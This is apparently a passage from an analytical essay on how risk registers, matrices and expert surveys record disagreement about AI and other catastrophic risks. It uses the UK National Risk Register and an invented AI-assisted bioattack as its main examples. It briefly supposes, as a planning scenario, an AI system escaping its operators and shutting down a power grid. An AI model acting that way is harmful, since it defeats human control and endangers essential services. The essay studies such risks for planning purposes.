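The most quotable people are poor representatives of their camp. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% is far above the concerned group's highest final estimate, 55%, and most people on his side of the argument would not accept it. Pairing it with Yann LeCun's "effectively zero" would therefore misrepresent them. A view held by only one or two people doesn't need its own column, but it can go in the register's notes, with the reasons for it, since it may turn out to be right.

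### A test for a real split

Before dividing experts into groups, a compiler should check whether their answers form distinct clusters, whether they still disagree when they use the same definitions, and whether the groups predict different things.

A compiler needs the individual answers to check for clusters. Suppose six experts say 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. Each estimate is about three times the one before it, so there is no natural place to divide them. A compiler who split them into two halves could report a "sceptical" median of 0.3% and a "concerned" median of 10%, and readers would imagine two camps with nobody between them. When estimates are spread this evenly, the register should give the overall median and the range.

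Wide disagreement doesn't prove that experts fall into camps. The six experts above would also differ widely without forming camps. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. But the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar median forecasts, so reporting each profession in its own column would show four similar numbers and hide the disagreement within each group.

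To check whether a gap comes from definitions, the compiler can ask the same people about a differently worded harm and see whether the gap remains. Rosenberg and colleagues defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which leaves out some disasters that most people would consider bad enough to count. So they also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the definition explained only part of the split.

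The answer format can matter as much as the wording of the question. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, which seems likely. Even so, a compiler should not compare one group's odds with another group's percentages.

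Organisers can also confuse a forecast of an event with a forecast of other people's opinions. Murphy and colleagues asked panellists to predict which scenario of AI progress the average panellist would say had come true by 2030. The institute later revised its post *Introducing LEAP* after a reader found an error in how it presented the answers.

A split between expert groups is useful to the owner of a risk when the groups make different predictions. If one group expects testers to find self-copying AI by 2030 and the other doesn't, the register can list the test and the date. If both groups expect the same events until 2050, no study in the next few years is likely to settle their dispute, and the owner should look for safeguards that both would support.

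Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups only partly pass this test. They still disagreed after the definition changed, and they made some different predictions, although resolving even the best cruxes would close little of the gap. But the groups are not evidence that the wider field has two clusters, because the organisers looked for sceptics with estimates below 1% and concerned people with estimates above 10%, and left out most of the people in between. Even so, the groups' final estimates nearly met, at 2% for the most worried sceptic and 2.4% for the least worried member of the concerned group. A compiler could fairly print both groups' figures as the views of 22 selected people, next to the spread of answers from a broader survey such as the Delphi study, if the questions match and the individual estimates are public.

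## What happens to disagreement when risks are ranked on a matrix?

A risk matrix has room for only one mark per risk, so whoever draws it must either settle any dispute about likelihood or severity beforehand or choose one view without saying so. The UK's National Risk Register is a useful example because the government explains its method in some detail. The matrix in the July 2026 edition has five bands for likelihood and five for "impact", the government's word for severity.

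### From a scenario to a dot

Each risk belongs to a government department, which starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. Officials ask for a scenario that is "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, according to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). They want to stop one department from submitting the best case for its risk while another submits the worst.

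The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or the next two for an attack. For attacks, analysts weigh the attackers' intentions against their capability and the target's vulnerability. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy, essential services and the environment, and the most severe of these largely determine the overall score. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives examples of the impact bands, which the 2026 scores still seem to follow:

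| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The labels for these numbers can be confusing. In its guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government describes the 5–25% likelihood of a pandemic as "high". On the scale intelligence analysts use, the same band is "highly unlikely". Both are defensible, since 10% is a lot for a national disaster but not for most other things. However, someone who saw only the labels would think they described different risks.

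Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government review the scores. Each panel has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The reviewers look for uncertainty and help to resolve inconsistencies in the impact scores, which helps catch mistakes. But they react to a department's figures rather than first writing down their own, and SaferAI's test with planted numbers suggests that seeing a figure first may move a reviewer's estimate closer to it. The published method has no step for recording how far the reviewers disagreed.

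The register does show uncertainty on each risk's own page, where lines extend from the dot to show how far the likelihood and impact might differ from the plotted scores. The government bases its confidence in a score on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that might change the answer. It does not list agreement among experts as a factor, although IPCC authors have to rate it separately. The lines could therefore look the same for panel A, whose members were all unsure, and panel B, whose members had split into two camps.

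Some of the lines are very long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the likelihood of a mass digital outage, a new risk in 2026, runs from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. On cost alone, the expected loss could be anywhere from £1 million (1% of £100 million) to more than £2.5 billion (25% of £10 billion). The summary matrix shows the outage only as the number 42, in the cell for 5–25% likelihood and "significant" impact, with no lines. Most readers probably use the matrix, because it is the chart that compares all the risks.

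### Cox's case against the matrix

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox compared matrix ratings with expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks.

Part of the problem is that the bands are wide. One cell in the UK matrix covers likelihoods of 5–25% and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. It includes both a 5% chance of losing £100 million, which is an expected loss of £5 million, and a 25% chance of losing £900 million, which is an expected loss of £225 million. The two risks get the same score, although the second has 45 times the expected loss.

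A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order:

| | Likelihood | Cost | Scores (likelihood, impact) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 24% | £900 million | 4, 3 | £216 million |
| Risk B | 26% | £100 million | 5, 3 | £26 million |

Risk B has the same impact score as risk A and a higher likelihood score, so any sensible reading of the matrix ranks B above A, even though B's expected loss is about an eighth of A's.

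Cox argued that matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more likely risks tend to be less severe, which is common. His example uses a grid with two rows and two columns. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 count as high. Suppose the two scores add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has one high score, so the matrix rates it "medium". A risk with 0.375 on both has no high scores, so it is rated "low". But the first has an expected loss of 0.065 and the second has an expected loss of 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has a lower expected loss than every low one, so a manager would do better to choose between them at random than to follow the matrix.

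Another of Cox's results matters more for catastrophes. Under fairly mild conditions, a matrix that sorts risks into high, medium and low priority can avoid blatant contradictions only if it gives low priority to everything in its lowest likelihood column. This is because each cell in that column includes risks with practically no chance of happening. On the UK's scale, the column would also include a 0.19% chance of a £10 trillion disaster, which has an expected loss of £19 billion.

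Many organisations then multiply the two scores to rank risks, which makes things worse. A 0.1% chance of 20,000 deaths scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, giving 5. A 2% chance of 100 deaths scores 3 for each, giving 9, so it ranks higher even though its expected number of deaths is 2 and the first risk's is 20. Adding the scores would suit the UK's scales better, because each step on either scale represents roughly a factor of five. Even then, the two risks would tie at 6, because the top impact band has no upper limit.

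The UK government can fairly reply that it doesn't use the matrix to calculate expected losses. It plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. A council that has arranged emergency water supplies can use them after a cyberattack or a burst main, so it doesn't need to know which is likelier. This is a good defence of the register as a planning tool, but a weaker defence of the government's list of "most significant risks", which is based on likelihood and impact.

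### Disagreement at the edge of a band

Suppose five members of a ten-person panel put the chance of a harm at 6% and the other five put it at 24%. All ten estimates fall in the 5–25% band, so the risk scores 4 and the panel seems to agree, even though half its members think the harm is four times as likely as the other half do.

Now suppose that half the experts say 4.9% and half say 5.1%. They almost agree, but the lower estimate scores 3 and the higher one scores 4. The compiler has to choose between the scores, and the choice moves the risk by a whole column.

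The top and bottom bands hide the most disagreement. Everything above 25% scores 5, so an attack that intelligence analysts consider "unlikely" can get the same score as one they consider "almost certain". The government says it set the top band low because all the events in its assessment are relatively unlikely. That makes sense for nuclear accidents, but it would make the likelihood column useless for AI-enabled fraud, which is already happening. At the bottom, an expert who estimates one in 600 and another who estimates one in a million both give a score of 1.

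The choice of pooling rule can also change the score. For the three experts who said 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the mean (7%) scores 4, the geometric mean of odds (1.3%) scores 3, and the median (1%) falls on the line between 2 and 3. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell which rule the compiler used, or that one expert would have given the risk a 1.

To protect secrets, the government also combines some sensitive risks into groups and plots the average of their scores. A group might contain one very likely, minor attack (5 for likelihood, 1 for impact) and one very unlikely, catastrophic attack (1 and 5). The average would be 3 and 3, a moderate risk that describes neither attack. In 2025 the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure, one of these groups, fell from 4 to 3. From the matrix alone, a reader couldn't tell whether every kind of attack had become less likely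 or just some.

Scores can also change greatly when a risk is reassessed. The 2025 matrix put the loss of drinking water in the "minor" row. A year later the government rated the impact "catastrophic", because further analysis had indicated much more serious effects on essential services. On the cost scale, the rating rose from millions of pounds to tens of billions. The new score may well be right, but nothing on the 2025 matrix marked the old one as less certain than the others.

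### One scenario for many possible disasters

The choice of scenario can remove a disagreement before anyone scores the risk. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report on risk planning, describes the reasonable worst case as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Rarity alone can't determine which extreme scenarios a department leaves out, because the matrix has a column for scenarios with less than a 0.2% chance.

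Suppose two experts agree that there is a 2% chance of an AI-assisted attack on British banks that costs £5 billion. One of them also sees a 0.5% chance of a much worse attack that wipes out financial records and costs £500 billion, and the other thinks that is impossible. The department writes up the £5 billion scenario, which both experts can sign and which has an expected loss of £100 million. It leaves out the attack they disagree about, which by the first expert's estimate would add £2.5 billion to the expected loss, 25 times as much as the scenario it wrote up.

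The 2017 register had one entry for pandemic flu, with between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths, and another for emerging infectious diseases, which included new coronaviruses. The second entry assumed several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed far more people than that, and its death toll was roughly the size described in the flu entry.

Some people had imagined something worse than the second entry described. In 2016 health officials ran Exercise Alice, which simulated a large coronavirus outbreak in the UK. Piers Millett, a biosecurity expert, told the Lords committee that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea of a disease that could still kill millions. But Roger Hargreaves, then the civil servant in charge of emergency planning, said there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be flu. If he was right, recording disagreement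 among the government's own assessors would not have helped much, because the doubters were not among them.

### Why AI has no dot of its own

The matrix covers "acute" risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response. The UK government has treated AI as a chronic risk, and it argues that estimates of probability and impact work less well for continuous problems that affect many systems at once. For its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025), officials instead reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how 26 chronic risks might affect each other and the acute ones.

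In some ways this suits disagreement better than the matrix does, because nobody has to turn a dispute about AI and work into a number from 1 to 5. The four pages on AI cover bias, privacy, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, and list short-term trends separately from longer-term uncertainties. For example, the government writes that the numbers of jobs lost and created are both uncertain. It also advises organisations that use the analysis to record different people's views of the same future and not let one set of values dominate.

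But AI becomes hard to see. The matrix shows pandemics, power cuts and floods among the country's biggest risks but has no entry for AI. It reflects AI's effects indirectly, because departments have to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, and the government says AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Even a large effect may not change a score, though. If AI raised the chance of a particular attack from 6% to 20%, its likelihood score would stay at 4.

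Loss of control is even harder to find, because the four pages on AI don't mention it. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control, Jarvis pointed to the science department's AI register. The new edition of the National Risk Register, published in July, still listed AI as a chronic risk.

The chronic label fits some AI harms better than others. Job losses and a slow decline in public trust are continuous, so a five-year probability wouldn't be very informative. But an AI system that escaped its operators and shut down a power grid would be an emergency. Experts disagree about whether loss of control would be gradual or sudden, so classifying all AI risks as chronic partly favors the gradual view. It would be more sensible to keep the chronic entry and add an acute scenario for a sudden loss of control, as the government already does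 when it separates climate change from floods.

The government now updates the register whenever it has better evidence, but it calls the chronic risks analysis a snapshot and has promised a new one only before the end of this Parliament, which could mean 2029. That may be soon enough for soil pollution, but by then much of the evidence on AI will be out of date.

A dot would still represent some harms poorly, especially near-term ones. None of the seven kinds of impact is specifically about civil rights or privacy. A hiring tool that discriminated against thousands of women would cause no deaths and might cost little, so it would probably get a low score or fall below the register's threshold. Departments collect information about harm to vulnerable groups, but the government treats it as qualitative evidence alongside the score.

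### What the reviewers wanted and what changed

The House of Lords committee, which had access to a confidential version of the government's assessment, concluded that it was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". The peers thought the system neglected chronic risks and risks that set off other risks, and was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact events. They also warned that scoring likelihood and impact could mislead people about priorities. Cox made similar complaints, but the peers also worried about the secrecy that kept local planners and businesses from seeing or challenging the assessments.

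The government had asked for an outside review in January 2021, several months before the peers reported. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* sets out seven principles for good practice and says that a diverse range of people should challenge risk assessments so that planners can find hidden weaknesses. In its account of the lessons from that work, the Academy recommends exploring uncertainty actively and making assumptions transparent. For a disputed risk, this is better advice than asking reviewers to resolve inconsistencies. If two experts give different scores because one assumes that banks keep offline backups and the other doesn't, knowing this is more useful to the risk's owner than a compromise score.

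Several things have changed since then:

- **Time horizon.** The government used to assess every risk over two years. It now uses five for accidents and natural hazards.
- **Likelihood bands.** One step up the scale used to mean a tenfold increase in likelihood. It now means roughly a fivefold one, so each band hides a little less.
- **Openness.** The 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* was the first that officials based directly on the classified assessment.
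- **Scenarios.** The government now considers several scenarios for some risks, and since Covid-19 it has broadened its pandemic planning to all five routes by which a disease can spread.

Considering several scenarios does the most to show disagreement, because it lets two views of a risk appear side by side. However, the 2025 edition adds a scenario only if the impacts or the planning would be substantially different. Experts who picture the same disaster but disagree about its probability by a factor of 100 would still get one dot on the matrix. The government could easily show their disagreement by printing the range of the panel's scores next to the department's.

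The peers' complaint about rare catastrophes has been only partly addressed, because the top impact band still starts at just over 1,000 deaths. A disaster that killed 2,000 people would score 5, the same as one that killed half the country. Saeri and colleagues' catastrophic level starts at a million deaths.

### A ranking by opinion

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) also ranks risks, but without scenarios or probabilities. The Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society. It calls them experts, though few specialise in AI. They considered the same 33 risks over three periods: 2026, the two years to 2028 and the ten years to 2036.

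For 2026, each respondent picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale. Only about 1% chose infectious diseases, even though a pandemic is in one of the worst cells on the UK's matrix. These results are compatible. If every respondent gave a trade war a 60% chance of causing a crisis that year and a pandemic a 5% chance, they would all pick the trade war. A question that allows one answer measures only which risk each person ranks first, so it can hide complete agreement that another risk is serious.

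For the longer periods, respondents rate the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranks the risks by their average ratings. These averages can hide a split among respondents, as they do in the Delphi study. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the steepest climb of any risk on the list. A register with a short horizon can miss this kind of change. The UK's matrix stops at five years, so a concern that people mostly have about the 2030s might barely show up on it.

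It is harder to say what the respondents expect AI to do. The World Economic Forum doesn't define a particular event, and it lists online harms and surveillance as separate risks, so someone worried about AI surveillance could report it under AI or under surveillance. The survey also doesn't ask about likelihood and severity separately over these periods. Someone who is certain that AI will cause moderate harm and someone who sees a small chance of extinction might both answer 5.

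A rank of 30th also does not contradict the estimates of Saeri and colleagues' specialists, who gave most AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A rank only compares a risk with the others on the list, so if respondents were alarmed about everything, the risk in 30th place could still be alarming.

Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. If the averages for 33 risks were evenly spaced between 3.5 and 5.1, adjacent risks would be 0.05 points apart. A fifth of the respondents could then move a risk up four places by each raising their score for it by one point. The World Economic Forum reports that geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of trade and finance as weapons, rose eight places in a year to the top of its two-year ranking. The risk may have grown that much, or recent news may have influenced the respondents' scores.

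## How would the same disagreement look in each kind of register?

In this invented example, a government's register lists two AI risks, both assessed over the next five years. Risk A is AI-enabled fraud. All ten experts on the government's panel put the chance of $50 billion in losses at 90%. Risk B is an outbreak that an attacker starts with AI's help and that kills a million people. Five of the experts put the chance at 0.1%, four at 2% and one at 20%.

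Comparing the two risks requires a price for a death. At $10 million per life, B would cost $10 trillion, which gives these expected losses:

| | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, all ten experts | 90% | $45 billion |
| B, mean | 2.85% | $285 billion |
| B, median | 1.05% | $105 billion |
| B, geometric mean of odds | 0.58% | $58 billion |
| B, five lowest experts | 0.1% | $10 billion |
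| B, four middle experts | 2% | $200 billion |
| B, highest expert | 20% | $2,000 billion |

B has the larger expected loss if its probability is above 0.45%. All three pooled values are above that threshold, so an owner who used any of them would rank B first. But five of the ten experts gave estimates below it and would rank A first. Someone who saw only a pooled value would not know that the panel was evenly split over which risk is bigger.

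The 20% estimate accounts for 70% of the mean. Without it, the mean would be 0.94% and the expected loss $94 billion, so this one estimate greatly changes B's expected loss but not B's rank.

### Ten experts in six formats

| Format | Risk A | Risk B | Which looks bigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List without weights | "Fraud" | "Biological attack" | Neither |
| Prose | "Experts expect heavy losses" | "Some experts consider this plausible, others do not" | Unclear |
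| IPCC terms | Very likely, high confidence | Extremely unlikely, low confidence, or no likelihood at all | A |
| Pooled estimate | $45 billion | $58–285 billion | B |
| Separate groups | $45 billion | $10 billion or $200 billion | Depends on the group |
| Matrix | 15 | 15 or 10 | A, or a tie |

The IPCC row assumes that the experts have good data on fraud. For B, a compiler who followed Mastrandrea and colleagues would write "limited evidence, low agreement" without a likelihood term. A compiler who departed from that guidance could call B "extremely unlikely" based on the mean or the median, or "exceptionally unlikely" based on the geometric mean of odds. The terms don't measure severity, so a reader who skims the ratings will see one risk rated very likely next to another rated extremely unlikely and may well miss the million deaths.

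Showing the experts in two separate groups works better. The five lowest estimates imply an expected loss of $10 billion, and the other five have a median of 2%, which implies $200 billion. A's expected loss of $45 billion falls between these figures, so the owner can see that the ranking depends on which group they believe. But the upper group's mean is 5.6%, nearly three times its median, so the compiler should still show the 20% estimate on its own.

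The matrix uses the UK's likelihood bands and multiplies the likelihood score by the impact score, as many organisations do. A scores 5 for likelihood. B scores 3 if the compiler uses the mean or the median, and 2 if they use the geometric mean of odds. With an impact score of 5, B gets 15 or 10 overall. The individual experts' overall scores would be 5, 15 and 20.

A's impact score of 3 is an assumption, and it affects the result more than any expert does. The UK government says the most severe consequences drive its impact scores. Losses in the tens of billions of pounds score 5 for cost, so A could score 25 and rank above B under every pooling rule. The UK Health Security Agency instead averages the scores for different kinds of harm. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) publishes three of the scales, on which A would score 1 for deaths, 1 for days in critical care and 5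 for cost. The average is 2.3, and disruption to businesses might bring it up to 3. Neither method is wrong, so two compilers who agreed on every fact about fraud could still put it in different rows.

UKHSA also draws arrows on its matrices to show confidence. An arrow means high confidence if it crosses no band boundaries, moderate if it crosses one, and low if it crosses two. The arrows are easy to read and would warn people not to take B's position too seriously. But like the lines in the National Risk Register, they can't show whether the experts are all unsure or disagree with each other.

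### How strong is the knowledge behind a number?

Two experts can both give an event a 2% probability even if one has studied fifty similar cases and the other is guessing. Their estimates differ in what risk scientists call strength of knowledge, which is how well the data, models and assumptions behind a probability support it.

Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, treat a probability as an assessor's judgement given some background knowledge K, written P(event | K). They argue that the assessor should report the weak points in K along with the number. In one of their examples, an analyst estimates the chance that a gas leak on an oil platform will ignite, but has only a crude model of how the gas spreads and doesn't trust it much. A manager who sees only the probability can't know that, so Flage and Aven would list the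 spread of the gas beside the probability as an "uncertainty factor".

They rate each factor's uncertainty as significant if any one of these is true:

- people don't understand the phenomenon well, or have no good model of it
- the assumptions are strong simplifications
- data are missing or unreliable
- experts disagree

A "minor" rating requires all four criteria to be favourable. Wilson and colleagues use the same criteria to classify knowledge as strong, moderate or weak.

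Disagreement alone would give B the worst rating, even if the experts had excellent data. Like the IPCC's confidence level, the label therefore doesn't distinguish a lack of evidence from a dispute about what the evidence means. A register can fix this by printing the answers to all four questions.

Flage and Aven also ask how far an input would have to move before the conclusion changed, which is more useful for B than the label. If the owner uses the mean, B's probability would have to fall by a factor of six before A ranked first. With the geometric mean of odds, a fall of less than a quarter would be enough. B also stays ahead of A as long as the value placed on a life is above about $1.6 million using the mean, or $7.8 million using the geometric mean of odds. An owner who doubts the $10 million figure can therefore see whether a different value would change the ranking.

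Some risk scientists go further and combine everything into one overall rating. Wilson and colleagues propose an "AI Risk Report Card" with boxes for the activity, the consequence, its severity, two kinds of uncertainty and the overall rating. Their worked example is a language model that screens CVs. Its selections were unfair in about 55% of tests by one common threshold and 21% by another. The card lists the harm as moderate, the uncertainty as high and the overall risk as "very high".

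The boxes are a good model for a register entry, but the overall rating would be a mistake for a disputed risk. If all ten experts had put B at 2%, and five of them then found reasons to lower their estimates to 0.1%, the mean would fall to 1.05% and the expected loss would nearly halve. But the experts would then disagree, so the uncertainty rating would get worse and the overall rating could go up.

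Leaving out strength of knowledge altogether can also mislead readers. *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* (Taarup, 2025) examines a national report in which Denmark's emergency management agency ranks threats using the opinions of government experts. The agency doesn't rate how strong the knowledge about each threat is. Experts on extreme weather can draw on many recent events, while experts on solar storms or nuclear accidents have to speculate more, but the report presents both kinds of judgement in the same format. Taarup concludes that the report may over- or under-represent some threats. That seems plausible, though Taarup doesn't identify a threat that the agency ranked wrongly.

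In *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, Thekdi and Aven (2025) asked risk analysts which ways of describing a risk were most informative, trustworthy and justified. The analysts favoured statements that included uncertainty and strength of knowledge over bare probabilities. But they are specialists, and a minister with little time might prefer the bare probability.

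### An entry that keeps the disagreement

Here is a draft entry for B. The details are as invented as the estimates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | An outbreak that an attacker could not have caused without AI, and that kills at least 1 million people |
| Horizon | January 2027 to December 2031 |
| Estimates (one dot per expert) | 0.1% ●●●●● <br> 2% ●●●● <br> 20% ● |
| Panel | Four biologists, four AI researchers and two forecasters, whom the compiler chose; estimates from before and after discussion in the annex |
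| Pooled value | 2.85% (mean, equal weights); median 1.05%; geometric mean of odds 0.58% |
| Strength of knowledge | Weak. Understanding: partial. Assumptions: strong. Data: no past case. Agreement: low |
| Most important assumption | Current controls on laboratory supplies stay in place |
| Reasons for the split | Causal. The 0.1% group thinks attackers lack practical skill, which AI can't supply. The 2% group thinks AI can supply much of it. The 20% expert also expects many more people to try |
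| Crux | Do novices with AI complete a harmless laboratory task far more often than novices without it? Trial reports in June 2027. If yes, the 0.1% group would move to about 1%. If no, the 2% group would move to about 0.3% |
| Review | July 2027, or after any serious attempt at an attack |

The usual fields for the owner, the planned response and its cost would follow.

The dots take up one row and show that half the panel is at the bottom and one person is far from everyone else, which a mean or a range can't show. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing confidence visually where possible for executives with little technical background. The picture has to be simple, though. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (2016) reviews ways to draw uncertainty on a risk chart, and Wilson and colleagues warn that non-specialists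 find such diagrams hard to interpret.

Each dot needs a written reason. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for one with every estimate. In their cyberattack study, one expert was supposed to estimate how much AI would raise a figure, but gave a number three times lower than the starting figure, apparently having overlooked it. If B's 20% came from a similar mistake, a compiler could spot it in B's explanation and ask about it. Without an explanation, the compiler could only keep the estimate or throw it out, and might throw out an outlier that was right.

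The entry labels the split "causal", one of five types that Koçak and colleagues use, along with factual, forecast, definitional and evaluative. The owner can use the label to judge what kind of work might help. A trial can inform a causal dispute, but if the experts had disagreed about whether to count deaths from the economic damage after an outbreak, the compiler would only have needed to rewrite the first row. If the trial didn't change the panel's views, a sensible next step would be adversarial collaboration, which Saeri and colleagues suggest for disputes that survive several rounds of a Delphi study.

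The assumption about laboratory supplies has its own row because all ten estimates depend on it. If a government relaxed controls on these supplies, all ten estimates would be out of date, including the ones that agree. *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) recommends ranking the assumptions behind a risk assessment and looking for possible surprises.

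The crux row includes the experts' predictions of how they would react to the trial's result. At a likelihood of 1%, B's expected loss is $100 billion, so the sceptical group would start ranking B above fraud. At 0.3%, the expected loss is $30 billion, so the 2% group would start ranking B below fraud. The trial is worth putting in the register because either result would change one group's ranking.

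Keeping the estimates separate also makes it easier to update the entry before the panel can meet again. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for combining expert judgement with new evidence. If each expert has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the three views have weights of 50%, 40% and 10%. Suppose the trial then finds that AI helps novices a lot, a result four times as likely if either of the higher estimates is right than if the lowest is. The weights become 20%, 64% and 16%, and the mean rises from 2.85% to about 4.5%. A compiler can't do this calculation from the original mean alone.

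A more ambitious entry could use the risk researcher Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's levels of increasingly detailed analysis, which the same paper describes. A "Level 1" analysis identifies the worst case, while a "Level 5" analysis gives a family of curves that show the probability of each level of harm and how confident the analysts are. For B, that could mean ten curves, one per expert, running from a thousand deaths to a billion. The curves would show whether the sceptics also doubt smaller attacks, but every expert would have to make many more judgements, mostly about events that nobody has seen.

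### Three ways to decide

Suppose the government can buy a $10 billion safeguard that cuts the chance of B by a tenth. It could also spend $10 billion on a programme that halves fraud losses, which would save $22.5 billion on average.

**Expected loss.** An owner who follows this rule buys whatever prevents the most expected loss per dollar. Under the mean, the safeguard prevents $28.5 billion of expected loss and beats the fraud programme. Under the median, it prevents $10.5 billion, which barely justifies its price and ranks it below the fraud programme. Under the geometric mean of odds, it prevents $5.8 billion and isn't worth buying. B has a larger expected loss than A under all three pooling rules, but the fraud programme can still be the better purchase because fraud is easier to reduce. The owner needs the pooled value, the name of the pooling rule and an estimate of how much loss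 each safeguard would prevent.

The mean suits an owner who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. An owner with reason to trust some experts more can change the weights, because the entry shows every estimate.

**Caution under deep uncertainty.** Uncertainty is "deep" when nobody can defend a particular probability. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes, so a rule that depends less on them is attractive. Aven (2019), in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, gives a simple rule of this kind, under which food is safe if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind that probability is strong enough. B fails the second condition, so the owner shouldn't close the entry just because half the panel says 0.1%.

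That principle doesn't determine how much to spend, but one way to decide is to compare how bad each choice would be if it were a mistake. If the government buys the safeguard and the 0.1% group is right, it spends $10 billion to prevent $1 billion of expected loss, so it is $9 billion worse off. If it doesn't buy and the 20% expert is right, it saves $10 billion but fails to prevent $200 billion of expected loss, so it is $190 billion worse off. An owner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would buy the safeguard.

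This rule's weakness is that it gives enormous power to whoever is most alarmed. If an eleventh expert said 90% and offered no argument, the cost of not buying would jump to $890 billion. The owner should therefore count only estimates whose reasons the other experts have examined and couldn't refute. The owner also needs to ask what harm the safeguard might do, because a safeguard that blocked vaccine research could cause deaths too.

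**Value of information.** This rule asks whether to pay for evidence before acting. It gives each expert an equal chance of being right:

| Estimate | Chance that it is right | Safeguard prevents | Net gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | $1 billion | −$9 billion |
| 2% | 40% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 20% | 10% | $200 billion | $190 billion |

Buying now has an expected gain of (0.5 × −9) + (0.4 × 10) + (0.1 × 190) = $18.5 billion. If a perfect study first revealed which estimate was right, the government would skip the purchase in the first row and avoid a $9 billion loss half the time. The study would therefore be worth up to $4.5 billion.

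Real studies make mistakes, so suppose the laboratory trial is right 80% of the time about whether the 0.1% group is correct. Even after a reassuring result, there would be a 20% chance that one of the higher estimates was right, and the safeguard would still prevent $12 billion of expected loss. The government would buy the safeguard whatever the result, so the trial would be worth nothing for this decision. If the trial were right 90% of the time, a reassuring result would reduce the expected loss prevented to $6.5 billion, and the government would not buy the safeguard. The trial would then be worth $1.75 billion.

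If the risk is constant over the five years, waiting six months for the result gives up a tenth of the safeguard's benefit. With the 90% reliable trial, the expected gain from waiting is about $17.7 billion, less than the $18.5 billion from buying today. The government would do better to start the safeguard now and run the trial anyway, particularly if it can pay in instalments and cancel after a reassuring result.

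### Is the entry worth the effort?

The draft entry is about 200 words long, excluding the annex. The UK's register already gives each risk its own summary, so the extra length is manageable for a list of that size. Nobody could write one this long for all 1,725 entries in MIT's repository, and there would be little point because many of them overlap.

Expert time is the bigger problem. If each of ten experts spent one day on background reading, two rounds of estimates, written reasons and a discussion, an entry would take ten expert-days. A register of 95 risks would take 950, or about four years of one person's working time. At $2,000 a day, an entry would cost $20,000, which is small compared with a $10 billion decision but a lot for a company deciding whether to buy a $50,000 security tool. People who know the subject are also hard to recruit, as SaferAI found with its ransomware estimates.

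Barrett and colleagues propose a Delphi study in which language models play all the experts, partly because other people could repeat it exactly. Such a study might help a compiler find objections or draft an entry, but it shouldn't supply the dots, because SaferAI's simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did.

Most risks don't need the full entry. The compiler can ask each expert for a quick private estimate and check whether the answers fall on both sides of a figure that would change a decision, such as B's 0.45%. If they don't, and the knowledge is strong, two lines are enough. Risk A would read "90%, all ten experts, good data on past losses". The strength of knowledge matters because experts can agree and still be wrong, as officials were when they expected the next pandemic to be flu. Under Flage and Aven's criteria, missing data are enough for the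 worst rating even when everybody agrees, so such a risk would still get a full entry.

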